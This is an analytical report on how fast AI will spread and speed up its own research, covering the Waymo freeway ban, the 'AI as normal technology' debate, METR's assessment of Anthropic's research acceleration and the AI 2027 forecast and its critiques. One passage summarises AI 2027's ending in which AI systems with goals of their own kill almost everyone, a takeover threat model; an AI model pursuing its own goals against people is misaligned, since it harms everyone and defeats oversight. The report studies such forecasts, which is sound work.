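The year's worst setback came on November 11, 2026, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because they had repeatedly driven into construction zones. The department called this "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The order covered only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere it offered them, which by its own count was five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo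 pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Days later it issued two recalls covering the whole fleet, because the cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped when police signalled to them by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

A regulator stopped Waymo's cars because they didn't handle roadworks properly. If they had, Waymo would presumably have kept its permit, so a more capable AI would have sped up deployment in this case. This counts against the view that institutions alone set the pace. But the cars still had trouble with closed lanes after well over 171 million miles, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that some lessons can only be learned slowly, through use.

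### Objections to the comparison with past technologies

A factory owner had to put up a new building, whereas an AI company can give a better model to hundreds of millions of people overnight. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this among the arguments for rapid diffusion. But Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "deployment is not diffusion". They say two months is long enough for curious people to try an app but too short for anyone to reorganise their work around it. ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million users a year later.

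Narayanan and Kapoor first dismissed the feeling that AI was arriving unusually fast as a cognitive bias, but they now concede that it has a real basis. People came to the internet gradually, as computers got cheaper and connections got faster, but with AI they have to decide whether to use each new capability as soon as they hear of it. Narayanan and Kapoor think removing that delay has probably sped up diffusion only slightly.

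AI might also handle its own adoption. The review attributes this argument to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects future systems to adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems. *Lab vs. Life* similarly argues that companies had to restructure jobs around earlier technologies, but a flexible enough AI could fit itself to the job. People currently do much of this work. OpenAI, for example, sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to build its models into their operations. That work is mostly intellectual, so AGI could by definition do nearly all of it.

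Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so better technical design cannot remove them. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century, although everyone can see the harm the delay does. Their argument is strong for laws and for changes that many organisations must make together. An AI could write Waymo's application for a freeway permit, for example, but the state would still have to grant it. The argument is weaker for learning curves and the redesign of a single company's work, where a patient and capable assistant could save years.

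Others expect competition to punish slow adopters. *Lab vs. Life* describes how nimble start-ups, lightly regulated countries or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws, might overtake more cautious rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor think that existing law, new regulation, customers' preferences and the fear of liability would hold such companies back, and that poorly controlled AI will often make too many mistakes to be profitable. They also doubt that competition always turns adoption into progress. In legal services and scientific research, they say, it leads to arms races in which everyone produces more but society gains little. Which side is right probably depends on the industry, since robotaxi companies need permission to use the roads, while most office software can be adopted without anyone's approval.

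The view may also fit too many outcomes to be testable. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their guide that their thesis seems "almost tautological" to many readers. They also said that people should not become more sympathetic to it after a disappointing model or more sceptical after a breakthrough. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accuses them of understating AI's impact while denying that they do. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* finds that they seem to allow for something very like AGI within a few decades, and questions whether that would be normal. When machines took over muscle work, people moved to brain work, and it is unclear where they would go if AI took over that too.

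"AI as Normal Technology" makes some claims that could clearly turn out to be false. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. But its general framework, a long causal chain from capability to social effect, is compatible with effects that take five years or fifty, so it is a forecast only if it includes a timescale.

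### Where they agree with the AI 2027 authors

Narayanan and Kapoor gave the clearest condition under which they would be wrong in an article they wrote with their main opponents. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in the same month as their own essay, describes AI automating AI research and becoming superintelligent within a few years. In November 2025, three of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, joined Narayanan and Kapoor in writing *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft.

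The statement uses "strong AGI" to mean systems that learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and at lower cost. Both sides agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, because automating one part of research only moves the bottleneck to another. They also agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if someone developed and deployed it within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that, in that case, their view would have failed or would no longer be useful.

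This concession moves much of the dispute from how fast the world will respond to AGI back to when AGI will arrive. But it applies only to "deployed" systems, so one that stayed in the laboratory would not count against their position.

They agreed on several forecasts too:

- By 2027 or 2028, AI could match or beat expert humans on all the benchmarks that leading companies were then reporting for their models.
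- At the end of 2029, AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website.
- Strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and early that year AI would still be unable to discover new science independently.

The forecast about science already looks shaky in light of Claude's protein binders and Scott Aaronson's expectations for mathematics.

Both sides think alignment, the problem of training AI to act in line with human values, is unsolved. They oppose giving current AI autonomous control over critical systems, and they support independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. They also agree that a rapid, secret improvement in AI capabilities would be dangerous, whether or not it led to superintelligence.

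The remaining differences are large. At the time, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. They think strong AGI cannot be developed in a laboratory alone and will need a feedback loop with the real world, which limits how fast it can be developed. AI 2027 predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Everyone accepted that benchmark scores overstate practical usefulness but disagreed about how much.

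### From the essay to STABL

A year later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a non-profit research organisation called STABL, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. Its founders state their worldview in four theses:

- Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could bring broad benefits.
- The speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects more than progress in capabilities will.
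- Existing institutions provide stability in a turbulent period, but they need serious reform.
- Society needs many defences against AI's risks. Alignment is only one of them, and resilience, the most neglected, should be central.

They also place themselves on a chart. The vertical axis shows how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks between capability and effect. Technological determinists, who expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks, are in the top left. The founders put many AI chief executives there, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who rely mainly on slowing AI's improvement to keep society safe. People who treat today's professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them are in the bottom right. The founders put STABL in the top right, where they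 see too little work.

Amodei fits this chart badly. STABL's founders illustrate determinism with the prediction of a century's progress within a few years, and link to his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. But his forecast already allows for bottlenecks, and he differs from STABL mainly in how quickly he expects people, helped by AI, to get around them. The founders call finding a bottleneck only the "starting point" of analysis. In medicine, for example, they want to know whether drugs can be tested faster and more efficiently, which is close to what Amodei asks of regulators.

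Their example of misplaced caution is resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers. But a car can be safer on average and still have a specific dangerous fault, and California acted on such a fault the day after they published.

The second thesis keeps the central claim of 2025, that people and organisations set the pace, along with the emphasis on resilience and the distrust of benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. This concedes little, since Narayanan and Kapoor had already said in 2025 that effects would be gradual even if capabilities advanced rapidly.

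Their treatment of recursive self-improvement has changed more. In the 2025 guide, they said they had barely discussed it because it could not remove bottlenecks outside the AI system, and that researchers were nowhere close to it. They admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if someone achieved recursive self-improvement. By July 2026, Narayanan was calling it a discontinuity that could make the framework no longer useful. In November it was at the top of STABL's research agenda, although the founders' first tests suggested that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research.

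The tone on policy has also shifted. The original essay argued that keeping AI under human control requires no "drastic policy interventions". STABL's founders say that adapting to advanced AI will take "dramatic institutional change". The two statements don't contradict each other, because control and adaptation are different problems, but the second would require governments to do far more.

The four theses leave out two of the boldest claims from 2025: that transformative effects will take decades, and that superintelligence, as usually conceived, is incoherent. The list is short, so leaving them out does not amount to retracting them.

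## AI research inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Narayanan now allows that recursive self-improvement could make his framework useless, so it matters whether AI is already speeding up AI research. Until late 2026, almost all the evidence came from the AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic. In November it concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI was the main reason.

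### What METR was allowed to see

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used for training. Some of the scores were for unreleased models. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to those models.

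Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

The redactions are a bigger problem. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers go faster, including estimates of algorithmic progress and information about bottlenecks, which outsiders would most like to see. Even with the full evidence, METR and Anthropic's own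 researchers found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of its conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

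### A trend that bends in October 2025

The main evidence that outsiders can examine is a graph of benchmark scores. The research group Epoch AI combines many AI benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic keeps an internal version called AECI. METR compared the growth of AECI scores from March 2024 to October 2025 with their growth since then.

| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier period |
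|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Other choices in the analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| Overall judgement, using the redacted evidence too | about 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised METR |

The main estimate implies that Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the earlier pace, in one year. But its 95 percent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on which models are compared and on the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the range from 1.1x to 2.9x is a better guide to the uncertainty than the narrower interval.

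METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4x. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The shape of the curve is also disputed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that public models alone could suggest a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise no change of pace, though the internal models make that hard to maintain. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits quite well. If so, part of the doubling was a one-off gain.

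### How much of it AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. For October 2026, it guesses that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, but describes this as a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

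nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments begun in 2024, suggests a different cause. In 2024 AI companies began to use large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on problems, to train models that reason at length before they answer. Progress on OpenAI's models roughly doubled in speed around then, while Anthropic's kept to its old trend. Anthropic's own doubling came in late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, by a similar factor, and nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 change because the agents of that time were too weak. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

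This is a serious alternative because it requires no new cause, and it fits METR's view of late 2025 fairly well. The disagreement is about why progress has stayed fast since then, and METR's reasons for crediting AI are mostly redacted.

The finding is also limited to "well-specified tasks", which someone can state clearly and grade reliably, such as fixing a bug that makes a test fail. This excludes much of what a senior researcher does, including choosing which question to pursue, deciding whether to follow up a confusing result and dropping a failing project. METR says it is uncertain how its benchmark figures relate to broader real-world capability.

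Training can also raise some scores without raising others. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated with reasoning models on three of four measures. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not directed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions, though it also had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

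### From twice the progress to ten times the speed

Ajeya Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), estimates that for progress to double, AI must be making Anthropic's researchers roughly ten times as fast. Cotra works at METR but neither worked on the assessment nor saw the unredacted version. She reasons backwards from the doubling in three steps.

**Training compute contributes separately.** A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and on how efficiently the training uses that power. Researchers improve the efficiency by finding better algorithms and architectures, which Anthropic has called "compute multipliers". The two combine by multiplication, so their growth rates add. Suppose better software used to contribute growth at a rate *a* and extra computing power at a rate *c*. If total growth doubles while *c* stays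 the same, software has to supply all of the increase:

new software growth = 2(*a* + *c*) − *c* = 2*a* + *c*

Software progress must now be three times as fast if software and computing power contributed equally before, or 2.5 times as fast if software contributed twice as much. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

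This step assumes that AECI rises in line with capability, measured as effective computing power. If reasoning training improved benchmark scores more than capability, software has advanced less than the formula implies. The step would also overstate the change in software if training compute had started growing faster, but METR is confident that it did not.

AI research requires computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labour. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas model, which is a CES function with an elasticity of 1, and gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so research output is the square root of their product. If experiment compute grows no faster than before, doubling output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

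The equal weights matter a good deal. If labour had a weight of 0.7, the range would fall from 4–9 times to 2.7–4.8 times. The assumed elasticity matters even more. At the 0.5 that Benjamin Jones uses for research in general, with equal weights, even infinitely fast researchers could only double output, so they could explain only part of a 2.5-fold rise in software progress.

A laboratory that works faster also uses up the easy improvements faster, so each new one takes more work. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and computing power made up for this. Cotra assumes that staff numbers are still growing at about the old rate, so AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at its new speed. She thinks that after several months the required speed-up may have risen from 4–9 times to about 10 times, though she calls this very uncertain.

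If Anthropic has been hiring much faster than before, new staff account for some of the extra labour she attributes to AI. And if reasoning training made new easy improvements available, ideas may have become easier to find for a while.

Errors in the starting figure also grow with each step of the calculation. This table shows the results of applying the first two steps to different overall speed-ups, assuming that software and training compute used to contribute equally. The 1.8x row represents a doubling in which AI caused 80 percent of the increase.

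| Overall progress | Software progress | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.6x | 2.6x |
| 1.4x | 1.8x | 3.2x |
| 1.8x | 2.6x | 6.8x |
| 2x | 3x | 9x |
| 3x | 5x | 25x |

METR would not have been surprised by either the highest or the lowest figure in the first column, so its assessment is consistent with researchers working 2.6 or 25 times as fast. Cotra is right that a gain in overall progress requires a larger gain in the work behind it, but this argument supports the specific figure of ten much less strongly.

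Cotra uses "ten times" to mean that researchers do ten days' work every day, with all their thinking, reading and talking sped up equally. This is a more demanding claim than saying each researcher has become a team of ten, because ten people working together get less than ten times as much done.

### What the companies report

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defines a threshold of dramatic acceleration, which the company reaches when progress is twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much and AI doing AI research is a plausible cause. In a securities filing in early November 2026, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, though Cotra thinks the company has already met it.

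Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

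Anthropic also publishes an automation index. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised the work. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may well be biased in Claude's favor, though a constant bias would not explain so steep a rise.

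Amdahl's law is a way to compare this index with Cotra's estimate. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research labour would go only 1.35 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, people would also have to do the other 74 percent about 7.4 times as fast with AI's help. A speed-up that large is possible for writing code but hard to imagine for a discussion about what to try next.

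The figures for code are the hardest to interpret. According to Infobae's October 2026 article on Anthropic's securities filing, Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September, and engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had reported an eightfold increase for the second quarter and called it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". If the two figures measure the same thing, code output rose more than fivefold in about three months. No other measure in the evidence rose that fast, so much of the new code probably adds little to research.

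METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated what the eightfold increase in code could mean for research output, though some of his colleagues disagree with his analysis. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI had not helped with the other half. In a Cobb-Douglas model, research output then rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa found that this result hardly depends on how easily code can substitute for other research work. If the two are poor substitutes, researchers have moved their time away from coding, so AI must have made coding extremely fast for them to produce eight times the code. If they are good substitutes, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up explains the same increase in code.

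The calculation also counts against the view that faster coding can barely help. If code and other work were useful only in fixed proportions, researchers who did equal amounts of each would never want more than twice the code. They are producing far more than that. But this argument assumes that they choose their work sensibly, which Kwa gives reasons to doubt. AI may use more lines for the same function, and writing code with it is fun. People also now write programs they would not have bothered with before, such as one that diagrams every dependency between a project's tasks. Allowing for wordiness alone could lower his estimate to about 2, but he settled on 2.5.

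His result was so stable partly by luck, because the effect of the elasticity almost cancels out when code output rises by about 7.4 times. It does not cancel out at the third-quarter figure of 45 times, for which the same formulas give a researcher speed-up of 3.7 with an elasticity of 0.5, 6.7 with 1 and 12 with 2. Code counts are therefore no longer much help in judging whether Cotra's tenfold estimate is right.

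Anthropic's staff put the speed-up higher still. In informal polls on Slack in October, where employees voted with emoji, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra notes how well this matches her figure. METR treated it as very loose evidence, and there are good reasons for caution:

- The median answer in an Anthropic survey in March was a fourfold gain in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered a true fourfold acceleration of all work very unlikely at the time.
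- In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, people put the median gain in their speed at 3x but the gain in the value of their work at only 1.4x to 2x.
- METR (2026) had earlier found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence, because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no.
- People can misjudge even the direction of the effect, as METR found when software developers in an early-2025 trial felt faster with AI but were actually slower.

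The increase from 4x to 12x in seven months compares answers to different questions asked in different ways, so it is better evidence that staff feel a large change than of how large the change is.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI published several years of data on the loss of its base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post of November 22, 2026. A base model is trained to predict text, before the company teaches it to reason or follow instructions. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI used its own code as the test text. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power and data used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

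This does not mean that OpenAI's research became seven times as productive. Lower loss does not translate into useful ability at a fixed rate, and the same gain could come from larger training runs, more suitable data or better methods. But the record weakens nostalgebraist's explanation, at least as an account of the whole industry. Reasoning training comes after pretraining, so its late arrival cannot explain why base models suddenly improved faster. OpenAI also had its reasoning acceleration in 2024, so this is a second acceleration.

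It is less clear whether AI caused the acceleration that began in early 2026. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it already has in mathematics. Since that places the largest effect in the future, the earlier acceleration may have started with human ideas.

### Whether experiments become the limit

One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. Now that AI does the implementation, they try far more ideas. This makes computing power a tighter constraint, because every extra experiment needs it and the number of chips is growing no faster than before.

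Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, thinks the evidence already rules out the strongest version of this worry. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) notes that some economists expected limited computing power for experiments to hold research back almost as soon as labour sped up. Labour did speed up, and progress roughly doubled even though computing power grew no faster. He has changed his view of later bottlenecks only slightly, and considers a later limit quite plausible.

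A calculation with the CES function shows why the doubling is so inconclusive. It assumes that research uses labour and experiment compute with equal weight, and that only labour gets faster.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with labour 10 times faster | With labour 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x |
| 0.6 | 2.1x | 2.6x |
| 0.8 | 2.7x | 5.3x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x |

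Cotra puts the acceleration of software at 2 to 3 times. With a tenfold gain in labour, any elasticity from about 0.6 to almost 1 would fit that range. Another tenfold gain would add only about a quarter to research output at an elasticity of 0.6, but would triple it at 1. An observer in late 2026 could not easily tell which case applied to Anthropic.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is the most direct evidence on the question, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Davidson also points out that some better algorithms may outperform existing ones only in very large training runs. If so, researchers could not find them by running many small experiments, however quickly they worked.

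Companies can ease the limit by buying more chips and by getting more out of the ones they have. Kwa estimates that computing power grows about threefold a year. With the weight of 0.45 that he takes from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, this growth alone would multiply research input by about 1.6 a year. Tom's Hardware reports that in an internal Anthropic test in which models try to make training code run faster, the result rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Code already used in a company's largest training runs presumably has much less room for improvement than the code in a test.

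Choosing better experiments would also help. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models do this on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Models designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them so that the models' programming skill would not affect the results. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best human attempt at each task, from a pool of 24 experts. Models' efficiency on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

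If that advantage held inside Anthropic, the company could learn as much from its chips as someone else would from 2.3 times as many. By Cotra's calculation, researchers would then need to work 2.7 to 3.9 times as fast, instead of 6.3 to 9 times, to produce a 2.5- to 3-fold rise in software progress. That would be much easier to reconcile with Kwa's estimate and the automation index. But there were only eight tasks, and Anthropic's researchers may choose experiments better than the recruits did. The tasks also have to be small enough for people to attempt, so the results may not apply to decisions about the largest training runs.

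### When nobody can check the answer

The contrary evidence comes from open-ended research, which has no clear target. In one test, AI agents wrote AI research papers, and expert reviewers rejected them. Kapoor and his colleagues at STABL stress this gap between checkable and open-ended tasks. They think a rising AECI score is weak evidence of how soon AI could run a research programme, because people still have to decide what is worth finding out and whether the answer is any good.

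METR's findings partly support them. METR found that AI working alone was not yet adding much to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life" and thought this might soon change. In April, Anthropic had written that its acceleration came mainly from engineering and much less from research judgement.

People who expect rapid change reply that progress doubled anyway. A company that keeps its human researchers does not need an agent that can produce a good paper alone, since it can combine their judgement with very fast execution. They also point to how quickly models are improving. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too. Mowshowitz thinks recursive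 self-improvement could be less than a year away if present trends continue, and several forecasters moved their dates earlier after the assessment.

Rejection is also a coarse measure. Leading machine-learning conferences reject roughly three-quarters of submissions, so a rejected paper can still contain competent work, and the decision doesn't show how close the paper came to acceptance. On the other hand, TasteVal gave its models a question to answer, and choosing the question is a large part of the researcher's work in an open-ended project. The two results are compatible if AI has become good at choosing the next experiment but remains poor at choosing the problem.

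In that case the judgement of a fairly small number of people would limit progress at Anthropic and OpenAI, and faster coding would help less and less. AECI would keep rising at about its present rate, which dprkay gives as 29 points a year, or more slowly. If AI is taking over the judgement as well, and experiment compute is not a bottleneck, each new model should shorten the wait for the next, and the line on METR's graph should become steeper again during 2027.

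## The AI 2027 forecast and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known forecast of AI taking over AI research, including the judgement involved. It is written as a story that follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 to about 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. Eli Lifland, who did much of the work on dates, ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme.

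Lifland retold the plot in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. By early 2026, AI software improves 1.5 times as fast with AI's help as it would with people alone. In early 2027, AI has almost automated coding, and China steals OpenBrain's model. AI then takes over the rest of the research, and about a year after automating coding it is superintelligent, meaning much better than the best people at every cognitive task. In 2028 it directs the building of robots and factories. The story has two endings. In one, the United States and China keep racing, and AI systems with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, which works.

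The year in the title is the authors' mode, the year they thought AGI was most likely to arrive. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, were later because AGI could arrive decades after 2027 but not decades before it. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the scenario as "what an 80th percentile fast scenario looks like".

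### From task lengths to a date

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to predict when the first big step, a "superhuman coder", would arrive. They defined this as a system that can do any coding task an AI company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per engineer on 5 percent of its computing power.

The forecast's simpler method extrapolates METR's time horizon trend. In March 2025 the best public model had a 15-minute horizon at an 80 percent success rate. Each forecaster chose the horizon at which a superhuman coder should exist, counted the doublings needed to reach it, and allowed 4.5 months per doubling. Each also gave a 40 to 45 percent chance that growth would be faster, with every doubling taking 10 percent less time than the one before. One argument for this speedup is that someone who can manage a one-month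 project needs few new skills for a two-month one.

With 2,000 working hours in a year, the basic arithmetic looks like this:

| | Jurkovic | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon needed | 1.5 months | 10 years |
| Doublings from 15 minutes | 10 | 16.3 |
| Date if every doubling takes 4.5 months | late 2028 | spring 2031 |
| Date if each doubling takes 10% less time | August 2027 | spring 2028 |

The full simulation added about four months for making the coder fast and cheap, and accounted for AI speeding up research along the way. Its median was 2027 for both forecasters.

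A second method started from the date when AI models would reach top scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research problems, and added time for each remaining gap. Lifland allowed 6 months for the step to working without ready-made tests, while professional forecasters at FutureSearch allowed 18. After the forecasters adjusted for everything the forecasting models left out, their median dates for the superhuman coder were 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch.

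Lifland says these calculations mainly served to explain the team's reasoning. They did not determine the dates in the story, partly because, he says, moving the plot by a year would have meant a large rewrite.

### The trend since then, and its weaknesses

METR first estimated in March 2025 that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, gave a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. By then, the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours at 50 percent success on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

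The fast pace has lasted longer than some people expected. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 analysis, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used so much computing power that companies could no longer expand it quickly. There is little sign of that slowdown in the November figure.

But the choice of tasks affects the trend. When METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, though the models had not changed. The new task set largely explains why the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. Most of the tasks also have checkable answers, though METR's November update added some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's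 staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The test has also been running out of hard tasks. In January, METR had only 31 that would take a person eight hours or more. It had timed people on just five of them, and the other times were estimates. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about five hours, with a confidence interval of roughly three to twelve hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, examined how errors in the human times affect the results. A plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. One untested possibility is that METR recruited stronger people for harder tasks, which could make the doubling time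 wrong too.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR's time-horizon trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent success, the trend implied horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as either company's figure.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If models' time horizon on real work were 33 times shorter than on METR's tasks but grew at the same rate, they would reach any given horizon about 18 months later on real work, which would delay the forecast without refuting it. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October. If that continues, the delay will keep growing. Four months of data from one company are too little to show whether it will, but the growth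 rate matters far more to the forecast than the present gap.

Nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation. Lifland set the threshold at ten years, 80 times Jurkovic's month and a half, mainly because he thought METR's tasks were much tidier than real work. Models would reach Jurkovic's threshold in about a year and Lifland's in just under three if their horizon started at 27 hours and doubled every 3.6 months. The wait would actually be longer, because both men set their thresholds for 80 percent success. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With his assumed doubling time of four months, that cut alone would bring his date forward by about six months.

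### A curve that always reaches infinity

The main technical attack on the original model came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. In titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the central complaint is about the faster version of the trend. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less, then infinitely many doublings take

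4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. Even a model that could manage only a nanosecond of work in 2025 would pass every threshold before 2029. This is why Lifland's much stricter threshold delays his forecast by more than two years in the slower version of the trend but only about eight months in the faster one.

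titotal had other objections:

- The forecasters treated the 10 percent figure as certain, though it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.
- Run backwards, the model implied that AI research in 2025 was about 66 percent faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the gain from AI was 3 to 30 percent.
- The authors fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation didn't use it. The forecasters had entered their own dates.
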